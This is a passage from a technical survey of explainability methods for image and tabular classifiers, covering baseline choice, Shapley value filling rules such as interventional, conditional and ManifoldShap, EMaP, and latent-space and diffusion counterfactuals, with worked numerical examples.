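The choice of baseline is still arbitrary even with a better path. In the circle example, moving the baseline from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), with the same input, classifier and manifold, changes the projected attributions from −2/3 and −1/3 to 2/3 and 1/3. x₂ therefore counts in favour of the score rather than against it. Both results are correct because they explain changes in the score from different baselines.

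Niwarthana and colleagues measured this dependence on real data in the Parkinson's study. They repeated the explanation with five healthy people as baselines and recorded how far the top 100 variants moved in the ranking. The standard deviation was about 260 places for the straight path and 120 for the chain. Even with the chain, a variant's place among the 1,654 depends heavily on which healthy person the patient is compared with.

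Some methods choose the baseline by a rule. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that chooses the baseline so that the resulting attribution lies in the tangent space. The circle example shows how this can mislead. At the input (0, 1), the tangent direction is horizontal, so the baseline (1, 1) satisfies the rule and gives attributions of −(1 + c) for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The attribution for x₂ is zero only because x₂ has the same value at the baseline and the input, and it would be zero even if the classifier depended strongly on x₂.

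Martino and Tschiatschek define the baseline by the classifier's output instead. Their method, FRInGe, starts from the photograph and changes it step by step towards an image for which the classifier gives all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability. Many images, including static, could produce such a prediction, so the image the method reaches depends on its step sizes and on a penalty that keeps the changes smooth. The method may also stop before the probabilities are equal, and the attributions then explain the difference between the photograph and whatever image it reached.

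## Removing features with realistic replacements

Path methods add up many small changes between a baseline and the image. A more direct way to find what a classifier depends on is to remove part of the input and see how the score changes. If covering a dog's head lowers the score for "dog" from 9 to 2, while covering the grass leaves it at 9, the classifier depends on the head rather than the grass. But a network built for 1,024 pixel values can't run on 900 of them, so the removed pixels have to be replaced with other values. These values play the same role as the baseline in a path method and raise the same problem, because a photograph with a black patch lies off the manifold.

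### Filling a gap in an image

The simplest ways to fill a removed region are to use the average colour of the training images (usually grey), a heavy blur, or random colours. All three look unnatural. A grey patch, for instance, has sharp edges that the classifier may respond to, so the change in its score may reflect the patch as well as the missing content.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, instead fill the gap with a generative model that takes the rest of the image into account. If r is the hidden region, $x_r$ its pixels and $x_{\setminus r}$ the remaining pixels, the probability of class c without the region is

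$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\big]$$

This is the classifier's average prediction over everything that could plausibly have been in the gap. Their method, FIDO, uses such fillings to find a small region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the object:

1. Give every pixel a probability of staying in the image, starting at 0.5.
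2. Draw a batch of random masks with these probabilities and fill in the hidden pixels.
3. Run the classifier on the filled images.
4. Adjust the probabilities so that the score for the chosen class stays high while as few pixels as possible remain.
5. After 300 batches, use the probabilities as the attribution map.

This takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor. The researchers also tried the opposite search, for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score, but the resulting maps contained more stray patches. They suspect that lowering a score is too easy, because with 1,000 classes, a change can do it by raising the score of any of the other 999. Adversarial examples rely on the same freedom.

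They compared the three simple fillings with three that depend on the surroundings: an average of nearby pixels, and the outputs of a VAE and a generative adversarial network (GAN), both trained to complete images. On 1,971 ImageNet photographs, maps made with the GAN had the smallest share outside the box marking the object. In a second test, on 1,533 photographs, they replaced pixels in order of their attribution and counted how many it took to lower the score by a given amount. Maps made with the VAE or the GAN needed the fewest pixel replacements.

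The second test also used the GAN to generate replacements, which favours maps made with the GAN. But maps made with the VAE and with nearby pixels also beat those made with the simple fillings, so this bias can't explain the whole result. The box test is weaker evidence because it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Suppose the mask hides one of a dog's eyes and the generator paints a new eye in its place. The score hardly changes, even if the classifier depends heavily on eyes. Realistic filling therefore measures what a region adds to the information in the rest of the image, which can differ greatly from how much the classifier uses the region. The same difference has caused a long dispute about Shapley values, for which the difference is easier to calculate.

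### The Shapley value

Removing one feature at a time fails when features can stand in for each other. If either of two watermarks is enough to give a score of 1, removing just one changes nothing, and both get an attribution of zero. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953, for the problem of dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Applied to a classifier, it removes features in every possible combination. Let N be the set of all n features, and v(S) the classifier's output when only the features in a subset S are available. The Shapley value of feature i is

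$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The formula gives the average change in v when feature i is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the features one by one. In the watermark example, whichever watermark comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. The Shapley values of all features add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. An image has too many features for a computer to evaluate all $2^n$ subsets, so it can only sample some of the orders.

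The formula leaves v(S) open, and there are two common ways to define it. Interventional filling takes the missing features from a randomly chosen training example, regardless of the features that remain:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Conditional filling, also called on-manifold, draws them from the distribution of examples that match the remaining features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

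Here $x_S$ stands for the remaining features, $\bar S$ for the missing ones and X for a random example. For a handwritten 3, interventional filling might insert pixels from a 7, while conditional filling completes the visible strokes into a realistic digit. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent, and that the choice of v often affects a Shapley attribution more than any other choice.

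In the bank example, every applicant pays tax of 0.4 times their income. Suppose the average income is 1, and an applicant has an income of 2 and pays 0.8 in tax. With interventional filling, the weights (1, 0) give attributions of 1 for income and 0 for tax, while the weights (3, −5) give 3 and −2. With conditional filling, both sets of weights give 0.5 for each feature, because either number can be calculated from the other. Conditional filling therefore shares the main advantage of tangent projection, which is that classifiers with the same scores on the data get the same explanation. It also avoids projection's dependence on units, since measuring tax in different units doesn't change which applicants match.

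### Conditional draws from a masked autoencoder

If there are only a few yes-or-no features, conditional filling can simply look up matching examples. In a collection of photographs, no two share half their pixels exactly, so a model has to generate the missing part. It also has to work for every subset of features that could be missing. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, do this with a variational autoencoder that has a second, masked encoder. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2022), in *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models*, describe a similar network, which learns as follows:

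1. Hide a random subset of the features of a training example.
2. Give the whole example to the full encoder, which returns a distribution of codes.
3. Give only the remaining features to the masked encoder, which returns its own distribution of codes.
4. Draw a code from the full encoder's distribution, and have the decoder reconstruct the hidden features from the code and the remaining features.
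5. Adjust all three networks to improve the reconstruction and to bring the two distributions of codes closer together.

The training objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x_{\bar S} \mid z, x_S)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x) \,\Vert\, r(z|x_S)\big)$$

where q is the full encoder and r the masked one. This is the objective of an ordinary VAE with the masked encoder in place of the fixed prior.

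The full encoder is needed only during training. The estimate of v(S) is the average classifier score over K completed inputs. For each one, the masked encoder maps the remaining features to a distribution of codes, and the decoder fills in the removed features from a code drawn at random from that distribution. One network handles all $2^n$ subsets, whereas several earlier methods had to fit a separate model to each.

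The choice of training masks matters when there are many features. By default, Olsen and colleagues hide each feature with a probability of one half. In a 784-pixel MNIST digit, this almost always hides between 45 and 55 per cent of the pixels. But the Shapley formula gives the same total weight to every subset size, so computing it well also requires good completions of nearly empty and nearly full images, which rarely occur in training. Olsen and colleagues found that a non-uniform choice of masks worked much better in simulations with many features.

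Frye and colleagues also tried a shortcut that generates nothing. They trained a network to predict the classifier's output from the remaining features alone. Under a squared loss, the best possible prediction is the conditional average, which is exactly v(S). The table gives the mean squared difference between the estimate of v(S) and the classifier's output on the complete input:

| Dataset | Interventional filling | Masked VAE | Direct prediction |
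|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone (shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error can't reach zero, because the remaining features don't fully determine the output. For the drug data, the lowest possible error is 0.0436, so direct prediction was almost as accurate as possible. It also needed about a tenth as many runs of the classifier as the VAE. But it requires training a new model for each classifier, while one VAE can be used to explain any number of classifiers trained on the same data. The table doesn't show that interventional filling is wrong, because the conditional average minimizes this error, and interventional filling estimates a different quantity.

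### The case for conditional filling

Frye and colleagues tested both kinds of filling on 10,000 artificial data points, each with 20 features, for which they knew the right explanation. Each point had a hidden value of 0 or 1, set by a coin toss. In 99 per cent of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of that value. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, identified the outliers with 100 per cent accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five largest Shapley values.

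Interventional filling was wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional filling made far fewer errors at every noise level. Interventional filling does worse because combining features from different data points creates new outliers. For example, if only the seventh feature remains, with a value near 1, and the other 19 come from a random data point, those 19 are near 0 half the time. The seventh feature then differs from the rest, and the explanation attributes to it an anomaly that the filling created.

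Interventional filling correctly described how the isolation forest responds to these spliced points, but it did not identify what distinguished the outlier from the real data, which is what someone investigating the outlier would want to know. The test also favoured conditional filling, because Frye and colleagues drew the missing features from the true conditional distributions, which nobody knows for photographs.

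Another argument concerns hidden discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then trained it further, penalising any change in its output when only the recorded sex changed. The original and retrained networks gave the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of people and were equally accurate. Retraining reduced the attribution to sex to zero with interventional filling, but left it about the same with conditional filling. Both results are correct. The retrained network no longer responds to the entry for sex, but its predictions still differ between men and women almost as much as before, because other features reveal a person's sex.

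On MNIST, conditional filling gave maps in which the pen strokes were clearly visible, while interventional filling gave fainter, more scattered ones. Frye and colleagues attribute the fainter maps to the spliced images, on which the classifier gave informative outputs only when most of the original pixels remained. But a map that traces the strokes could reflect the data more than it reflects the classifier, as their analysis of a perfect model shows.

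Suppose a model's output is the true probability p(y | x) of a label y. Averaging it over the conditional distribution of the missing features gives

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] = p(y \mid x_S)$$

This is the probability of the label given the remaining features, and it does not depend on the model. A feature's Shapley value then measures how informative the feature is about the label. Frye and colleagues checked this with data on drug use, where a random forest used ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results closely matched the conditional Shapley values of the original forest, even though that forest was only 82 per cent accurate.

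### Credit for a feature the model ignores

The same property is the main objection to conditional filling. Suppose the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$ completely. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 in the input. With conditional filling, the values are:

- v(∅) = 0, the average of x₁.
- v({1}) = 1, because x₁ is available.
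- v({2}) = 0.9, because examples with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of 0.9.
- v({1, 2}) = 1.

The Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0) + (1 - 0.9)\big] = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9 - 0) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.45$$

The ignored feature gets almost half the credit. With interventional filling, v({2}) is 0 and the attributions are 1 and 0.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional filling is right in principle. They distinguish between the true features of an object and the numbers that someone enters into the model. In the world, the true features may be correlated for all sorts of reasons. But the model's output depends only on the numbers entered, and changing one of them leaves the others as they were. Observing that x₂ is 1 is evidence that x₁ is high, while entering a 1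 for x₂ has no effect on x₁. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(…) means setting a variable rather than observing it,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is interventional filling. The argument relies only on the fact that a model's inputs cause its output, not on knowledge of cause and effect in the outside world.

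Under Shapley's theory, a player who never contributes gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain that this guarantee applies to v, not to f. With conditional filling, v({2}) differs from v(∅), so x₂ contributes to v and can get 0.45 even though f ignores it.

Janzing and colleagues wrote partly in response to SHAP, the software that popularized Shapley values for explaining models. Its creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, defined v(S) by conditional filling and used interventional filling only as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think v(S) should instead be defined by interventional filling, and they warn other researchers against "improving" the software by making its filling more conditional.

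The two rules can even give the same feature opposite signs. Frye and colleagues suggest an example with disease severity, treatment and death. Suppose a model predicts a risk of death of 10 per cent for untreated mild cases and 8 per cent for treated ones, and of 50 per cent for untreated severe cases and 45 per cent for treated ones. Half the patients are severe cases. Doctors treat 80 per cent of severe cases and 20 per cent of mild ones, so the average prediction is 27.8 per cent.

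For a treated patient with a severe case, conditional filling attributes +4.4 percentage points to the treatment, and interventional filling attributes −1.9. The first number is positive because patients who receive treatment are usually very ill, and the second is negative because the model predicts a lower risk with treatment than without it. It could be dangerous for a doctor to conclude from the positive number that treatment raises the predicted risk.

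Janzing and colleagues show that interventional filling correctly describes how the model responds to spliced inputs, but those inputs are still unrealistic. They do not show that the responses matter, which is especially doubtful if the model's owner could have altered them to hide discrimination.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. They show on health survey data that the objection applies in practice. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Conditional filling also gave credit to body mass index, which the model never received, and this lowered the attributions of the other features. The attributions therefore depend on which unused features a researcher includes. Chen and colleagues note that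 crediting unused features can help detect a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature, although a simple correlation analysis can do the same.

Their example of when to use interventional filling is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on data from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

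This test favours interventional filling by design. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the interventional Shapley value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is how much the output falls when feature i moves to its average, so no other ranking could do better. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the rest, but a person who earns more usually pays more tax.

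Chen and colleagues' example for conditional filling uses measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model whose penalty sets many weights to zero. When several genes are strongly correlated, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, so it can easily drop a gene that affects the response. Conditional filling spreads credit over the whole group. When genes were ranked by credit, it had found more of the 40 than interventional filling at every position in the ranking.

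An elastic net adds a second penalty to the lasso's, which spreads the weights over correlated genes. Its interventional Shapley values, which need no conditional filling, recovered the true genes about as well as the lasso's conditional values. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the elastic net took seconds. So even when the question is about the data, choosing a suitable model may be better than changing the explanation. Chen and colleagues conclude that most uses of explanation methods call for attributions that are true to the model.

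They also suggest a way to avoid choosing between the two rules, which agree when features are independent. A model rewritten in terms of independent factors would therefore have a single set of Shapley values. The latent dimensions of a VAE are natural candidates for these factors because its prior treats them as independent. The attributions would then apply to latent dimensions instead of pixels, so someone would have to work out what each dimension means.

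### Discarding unrealistic combinations

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It fills in the missing features independently of the remaining ones, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but discards any combination that falls outside a region Z of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}_Z(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]}{\mathbb{P}\big[(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big]}$$

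Here $\mathbf{1}_Z$ is 1 inside Z and 0 outside it. The second form holds when the model's inputs can be set separately, as in Janzing and colleagues' argument. One choice of Z is the smallest region that contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9 per cent. A VAE can estimate this region because its training objective is a lower bound on the log density of an input.

In the example with f = x₁ and a correlation of 0.9, suppose Z contains 99.9 per cent of the data. With x₂ = 1, the region allows only values of x₁ between −0.66 and 2.46. The average of the independent draws in this range is about 0.41, so v({2}) is 0.41, compared with 0 for interventional filling and 0.9 for conditional filling. The attributions also depend on how strongly the features are correlated:

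| Filling rule | x₁ and x₂, correlation 0.9 | x₁ and x₂, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| ManifoldShap | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.505 and 0.495 |

ManifoldShap gives up this accuracy for protection against manipulation. Taufiq and colleagues proved that if two models differ by at most δ everywhere in Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, however much the models differ outside Z. They also proved that no other filling rule with this kind of guarantee makes draws closer to interventional ones. An earlier method instead multiplies the model's output by the density of the data, but this can change which feature matters. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal features and the model is $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$, the product depends only on x₂, although the model depends only on x₁.

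In one test, the model again simply output x₁, and the correlation between x₁ and x₂ was 0.85. Interventional filling always gave x₁ the larger attribution. ManifoldShap ranked x₂ first for 4 per cent of the inputs, and conditional filling did so for more than 30 per cent. The researchers then made the model depend strongly on x₂ outside the region containing 99.9 per cent of the data. The share of inputs with x₂ ranked first rose to more than half for interventional filling, but only to about 10 per cent for ManifoldShap.

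Another test of ManifoldShap used records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The classifier's predictions depended only on race for realistic inputs, and on two invented features correlated with race for unrealistic ones. This design follows a 2020 attack by Dylan Slack and colleagues, in which a biased model detects an explanation method's artificial inputs and switches to harmless behaviour. Interventional filling ranked an invented feature first more often than race because of the switch, and conditional filling did so because of the correlation. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an invented feature first. The result is encouraging, but the classifier switched at the edge of the same estimated region of realistic inputs that ManifoldShap used, and a real attacker would be unlikely to use exactly the auditor's estimate.

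The remaining drawback depends on how thin the data manifold is. Taufiq and colleagues found that ManifoldShap behaves much like conditional filling at a correlation of 0.99, in line with the table. A larger region brings the result closer to interventional filling but gives less protection. The definition also requires independent draws to have a nonzero probability of landing in Z. On an exact manifold with fewer dimensions than the ambient space, that probability is zero, so Z has to be a layer with some thickness. A layer thin enough to contain only realistic photographs would exclude nearly every splice of two photographs, so the method would have to discard almost all its draws. Taufiq and colleagues tested ManifoldShap with up to 500 features, but not on images.

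### Noise at right angles to the manifold

Vu, Mai and Thai (2025), in *EMaP*, also use the data manifold but reach the opposite conclusion about directions, arguing that perturbations should be normal to the manifold. They start from LIME, which perturbs an input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a linear function whose weights serve as the attribution.

Part of their argument is about recovering the model's weights. In the bank example, the weights (1, 0) and (3, −5) give the same scores along the line of real applicants, so perturbations along that line can't distinguish them. A step of (0.4, −1), normal to the line, changes the first score by 0.4 and the second by 6.2. Tangent projection discards this difference as arbitrary, whereas EMaP measures it. EMaP describes the function the bank built, including its behaviour just off the manifold, while tangent projection and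 conditional filling describe only its effect on realistic applicants.

The other part comes from topology, the study of properties such as gaps and holes. Moving points along the manifold can close a gap between two groups of data, and a model trained on separate groups may then behave erratically. Normal moves distort the data less. If two points are 1 apart and each moves 0.1 towards the other, the distance shrinks to 0.8. If they move 0.1 in opposite normal directions, the distance grows only to about 1.02. Vu and colleagues proved that, for data on a flat manifold and small moves of equal length, the worst tangent moves distort distances at least as much as any normal moves. In simulations on ten datasets, including MNIST, normal moves also preserved gaps and holes better on average.

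To explain an image, EMaP proceeds as follows:

1. Map the training data to two or three dimensions with UMAP, a standard method for visualising data.
2. Choose the image and some training examples from each class as starting points.
3. Estimate a flat tangent space at each starting point.
4. Add random noise to each starting point and subtract the tangent part of the noise.
5. Fit LIME's linear function, giving more weight to perturbed points that are close to the image on the low-dimensional map.

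On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, EMaP had the lowest infidelity of the tested methods that use only a model's outputs. A detector like the one in Slack and colleagues' attack was also much worse at recognising EMaP's perturbations than those of LIME or SHAP. EMaP needed around four minutes of preparation, and each explanation then took about twice as long as with LIME.

The normal directions probably do not explain these gains. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing two or three tangent directions reduces the noise's squared length by less than 0.4 per cent on average. Most estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension are also well above three, so EMaP's noise still contains many tangent directions. The improvement over LIME may come mainly from the extra starting points and the different way of measuring distance.

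EMaP also protects against only one kind of manipulation. Slack and colleagues' attack depends on recognising artificial inputs, which is difficult when the noise is tiny. Vu and colleagues did not test the alteration in Anders and colleagues' theorem, which changes the slope normal to the manifold at the real data points. This alteration needs no detector, and a method that measures the normal slope would return whatever slope the bank had put there.

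## Counterfactual images found through the latent space

Removing part of an image tests whether a classifier depends on that part. A counterfactual changes the image until the classifier assigns it to a different, chosen class, so it can also reveal properties that have no particular place in the image. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, give the example of a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square, so a classifier could tell them apart by size alone. An attribution map can only highlight the shape already there, while a counterfactual could show a square growing until the classifier classifies it as a circle.

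### Gradient ascent on pixels

The simplest way to look for a counterfactual is to follow the input gradient. For a target class c and a small step size η, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla f_c(x)$$

and the search stops when the classifier is confident of class c. The final image usually looks the same as the original.

Suppose the score for 8 has a slope of either 0.1 or −0.1 in each of 1,024 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 1,024 × 0.1 × 0.02, or about 2. A person would hardly notice a 2 per cent change in brightness, and if the signs follow no visible pattern, the change looks like faint static. If the direction of each pixel's change were random instead, the score would typically move by only about 0.06.

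The manifold helps explain why the pattern means nothing to a person. A short step along the gradient raises the score by η times the gradient's squared length. This squared length is the sum of a part tangent to the manifold and a part normal to it. For the ordinary classifier that Bordt and colleagues trained on generated digits, the normal part was about 90 per cent of the total, so the same share of the increase in the score comes from changes that lead away from realistic digits.

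Dombrowski and colleagues measured this effect on points from a helix in three dimensions, where they could calculate the distance to the manifold exactly. The upper half of the helix was one class and the lower half the other. In 1,000 successful searches that followed the gradient in the ambient space, the median distance from the final point to the helix was 2.34. When they searched the latent space of a generative model instead, the median distance was 0.01.

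### Searching the code

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced the best-known version of this search, called REVISE. They designed it mainly for people whom an automated system has turned down, for example for credit, and who want to know which realistic changes would reverse the decision. *xGEMs* (2018) had proposed nearly the same search a year earlier. With an encoder e and a decoder g, REVISE looks for a code z that minimises

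$$\ell\big(f(g(z)),\, c\big) + \lambda\, \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\, g(z)\big)$$

The first term is the classifier's loss for the target class c, and the second is a penalty on the distance from the original. For an image, the search works as follows:

1. Encode the image x to get a starting code.
2. Decode the current code and run the classifier on the result.
3. Pass the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder to the code, and take a small step that lowers the objective.
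4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier's label changes. The decoded image is the counterfactual.

The decoder generates every image in the search, including the starting reconstruction, so the search can't add noise that the decoder is unable to produce. If the autoencoder blurs the background, the blur also appears in the counterfactual, so a user should compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction rather than the photograph.

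This search only works with a good decoder. Altmeyer, van Deursen and Liem (2023), in *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals*, used REVISE to turn a handwritten 9 into a 4. With a strong VAE, the search removed the top of the 9 and left a convincing 4. With a weak one, it failed to produce a valid counterfactual. Even a generally good decoder can produce impossible combinations of values. For one credit card client, Joshi and colleagues' search produced a most recent bill of 2,060 but a largest bill over the past six months of only 1,549.

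Joshi and colleagues also tested whether counterfactuals can expose a biased classifier. They trained two networks to tell black hair from blond hair in celebrity photographs. The first was trained on the standard training images, in which most blond people are women, and the second only on black-haired men and blond women. A single VAE, trained on all the faces without labels, supplied the manifold for both. When REVISE changed the hair colour, a separate gender classifier's label also changed in 17.0 per cent of cases for the first network and 43.2 per cent for the second.

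Because both searches used the same VAE, the difference between them almost certainly comes from the hair classifiers. The 17.0 per cent, however, could reflect the first network's bias or a tendency of the VAE to change hair and facial features together.

### How the decoder's scale affects the result

With J as the decoder's Jacobian, the gradient of the score with respect to the code is $J^{\top}\nabla f_c(x)$. A latent step of size η along it changes the image by

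$$\Delta x \approx \eta\, J J^{\top} \nabla f_c(x) = \eta \sum_i s_i^2 \,\big(u_i^{\top} \nabla f_c(x)\big)\, u_i$$

where the $u_i$ are the decoder's tangent directions and the $s_i$ its singular values. Like tangent projection, this step removes the normal part of the gradient, but it also multiplies each tangent part by $s_i^2$, which depends on the decoder and not on the classifier.

Suppose the decoder has two tangent directions. The first makes a digit lean and has a singular value of 3, and the second closes a gap in the digit's outline and has a singular value of 0.5. The classifier's gradient is 1 in the first direction, 2 in the second, and 5 in some normal direction. Tangent projection gives (1, 2, 0), which correctly shows that the classifier is twice as sensitive to the gap as to the lean. A latent step moves the image by η(9 × 1, 0.25 × 2, 0) = η(9, 0.5, 0). The digit leans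 over and the gap hardly closes, so someone looking at the counterfactual would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the lean.

Another decoder could generate the same set of images with singular values of 1 and 2. The move would then be (1, 8, 0), which closes the gap and hardly affects the lean. The classifier and the learned manifold are the same in both cases, but the visible change is almost the opposite.

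The decoder's scale carries some information about the data. If the decoder is linear and the codes of real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension, $JJ^{\top}$ is the covariance matrix of the images, so a large singular value of $J$ marks a direction in which real images differ a lot. Latent search favours changes that are common in the data, which makes it reasonable for choosing a plausible counterfactual but poor for finding out what the classifier is sensitive to.

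A different latent step recovers the plain projection. Instead of $J^{\top}\nabla f_c$, we can use

$$\Delta z = \eta\, (J^{\top}J)^{-1} J^{\top} \nabla f_c(x)$$

which moves the image by $\eta J (J^{\top}J)^{-1}J^{\top}\nabla f_c(x) = \eta P\,\nabla f_c(x)$, provided that no column of J is a combination of the others. In the example, the ordinary latent gradient is (3 × 1, 0.5 × 2) = (3, 1). Dividing by the squared singular values gives (0.33, 4), and the decoder turns this into an image change of (1, 2). The matrix $J^{\top}J$ is the pullback metric that geodesic path methods use to measure length, so the corrected step is the steepest ascent when distance is measured in pixels.

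The correction can make latent steps too large when singular values are small. A direction with a singular value of 0.01 and a gradient of 1 gives a latent step of 100 times η, which can easily take the code outside the region that real images occupy. The decoder may also hardly use such directions. As in tangent projection, the user has to choose a cutoff.

REVISE's distance penalty can have the same effect as the correction if the search runs long enough. Suppose the penalty is λ times the squared pixel distance, and the changes are small enough to treat both networks as linear. The search then eventually moves the image by $P\,\nabla f_c(x)/(2\lambda)$, whatever the singular values are. But it converges in each direction at a rate proportional to the squared singular value, so in the example the lean converges 36 times as fast as the gap. REVISE stops as soon as the label changes, and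 for the faces Joshi and colleagues set λ to only 0.01, so the result can still depend heavily on the decoder's scale.

Some later methods omit the distance penalty. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) repeats the plain latent step, so the decoder's scale affects its results throughout. The method works with any generator that has a low-dimensional latent code.

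### Diffeomorphic counterfactuals

Dombrowski and colleagues gave latent search a theoretical basis. They map between images and codes with a normalizing flow, which is a diffeomorphism (a smooth map with a smooth inverse). This amounts to a change of coordinates, so every image has exactly one code and encoding loses no information. The search follows the gradient of the target class with respect to the code until the classifier's confidence passes a threshold, usually 99 per cent. It has no distance penalty, which makes it the limit of REVISE as λ goes to zero.

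A latent step does not completely remove the normal part of the gradient, because a flow's Jacobian has no zero singular values. Their main theorem is that a good flow makes this part very small. If the data fill a layer of thickness δ around a d-dimensional manifold, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the flow's distribution is less than some ε < 1, then the factor multiplying each normal component of the gradient goes to 0 as δ goes to 0.

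The proof rests on the flow's need to squeeze its codes into a thin layer:

1. A small divergence means that more than 1 − ε of the flow's probability lies inside the layer.
2. The codes follow a fixed distribution, such as the normal distribution, whose density has an upper limit. The codes that land in the layer therefore fill a region that does not shrink along with δ.
3. As δ gets smaller, the flow can only fit this region into the layer by compressing it more strongly in the normal directions. The singular values in those directions go to zero.

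For example, if the data have a spread of 1 along the manifold and 0.01 across it, a well-trained flow has singular values of roughly 1 and 0.01. A latent step then multiplies the normal part of the gradient by roughly 0.0001. If the normal part were ten times as large as the tangent part, it would still contribute about a thousandth as much to the move.

The theorem does not quantify how small the normal part is for data of a given thickness. It assumes a well-trained flow, and standard flows become numerically unstable when the data are very thin. It also does not cover the relative sizes of the tangent moves, which still depend on the squared singular values.

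Flows need a lot of memory for large images, so Dombrowski and colleagues also offer an approximate version that uses an autoencoder or a GAN. A second theorem covers these models, but it assumes the generator can produce every image on the manifold. This assumption can fail in practice, as when their GAN for faces failed to reproduce an arm in one photograph and altered detailed backgrounds in others.

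The researchers turned handwritten 4s into 9s, made hair blond, and changed healthy chest X-rays into ones with an enlarged heart. The latent search closed the gap at the top of the 4 but kept its slant and stroke width. On the X-rays, it mostly brightened the central region, which made the heart look larger. Gradient ascent on pixels also reached the target confidence but added only noise. In another test, with a network that counts people in pictures of a shopping mall, the latent search added pedestrians at the edges or near dark areas.

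To check that the changes were meaningful, Dombrowski and colleagues tested the results with simpler classifiers that they had trained separately. These classifiers recognised the target class much more often in the latent counterfactuals than in the images from pixel ascent. The real images nearest to the latent counterfactuals were also more often of the target class. Both tests measure how plausible the images are, rather than how faithfully they explain the original network. If that network recognised blond hair by a photographer's logo, a faithful counterfactual would change the logo, and the separately trained classifiers would correctly detect no blond hair.

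The circles and squares example has a similar difficulty. If a generator is trained only on large circles and small squares, nothing in its training would lead it to produce a large square. A search through its latent space would probably change size and shape together, so the counterfactual would look the same whether the classifier uses size or shape.

### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

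A diffusion model can also keep a counterfactual realistic, without a short code. The best-documented medical example concerns photographs of the retina. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, trained classifiers for diabetic eye disease on about 47,000 photographs, and a diffusion model on these and some 2,600 others. To turn a healthy eye into a diseased one, or the reverse, their method works as follows:

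1. Add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of the diffusion process, so that its overall structure survives.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate a slightly less noisy image.
3. Shift this estimate in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class.
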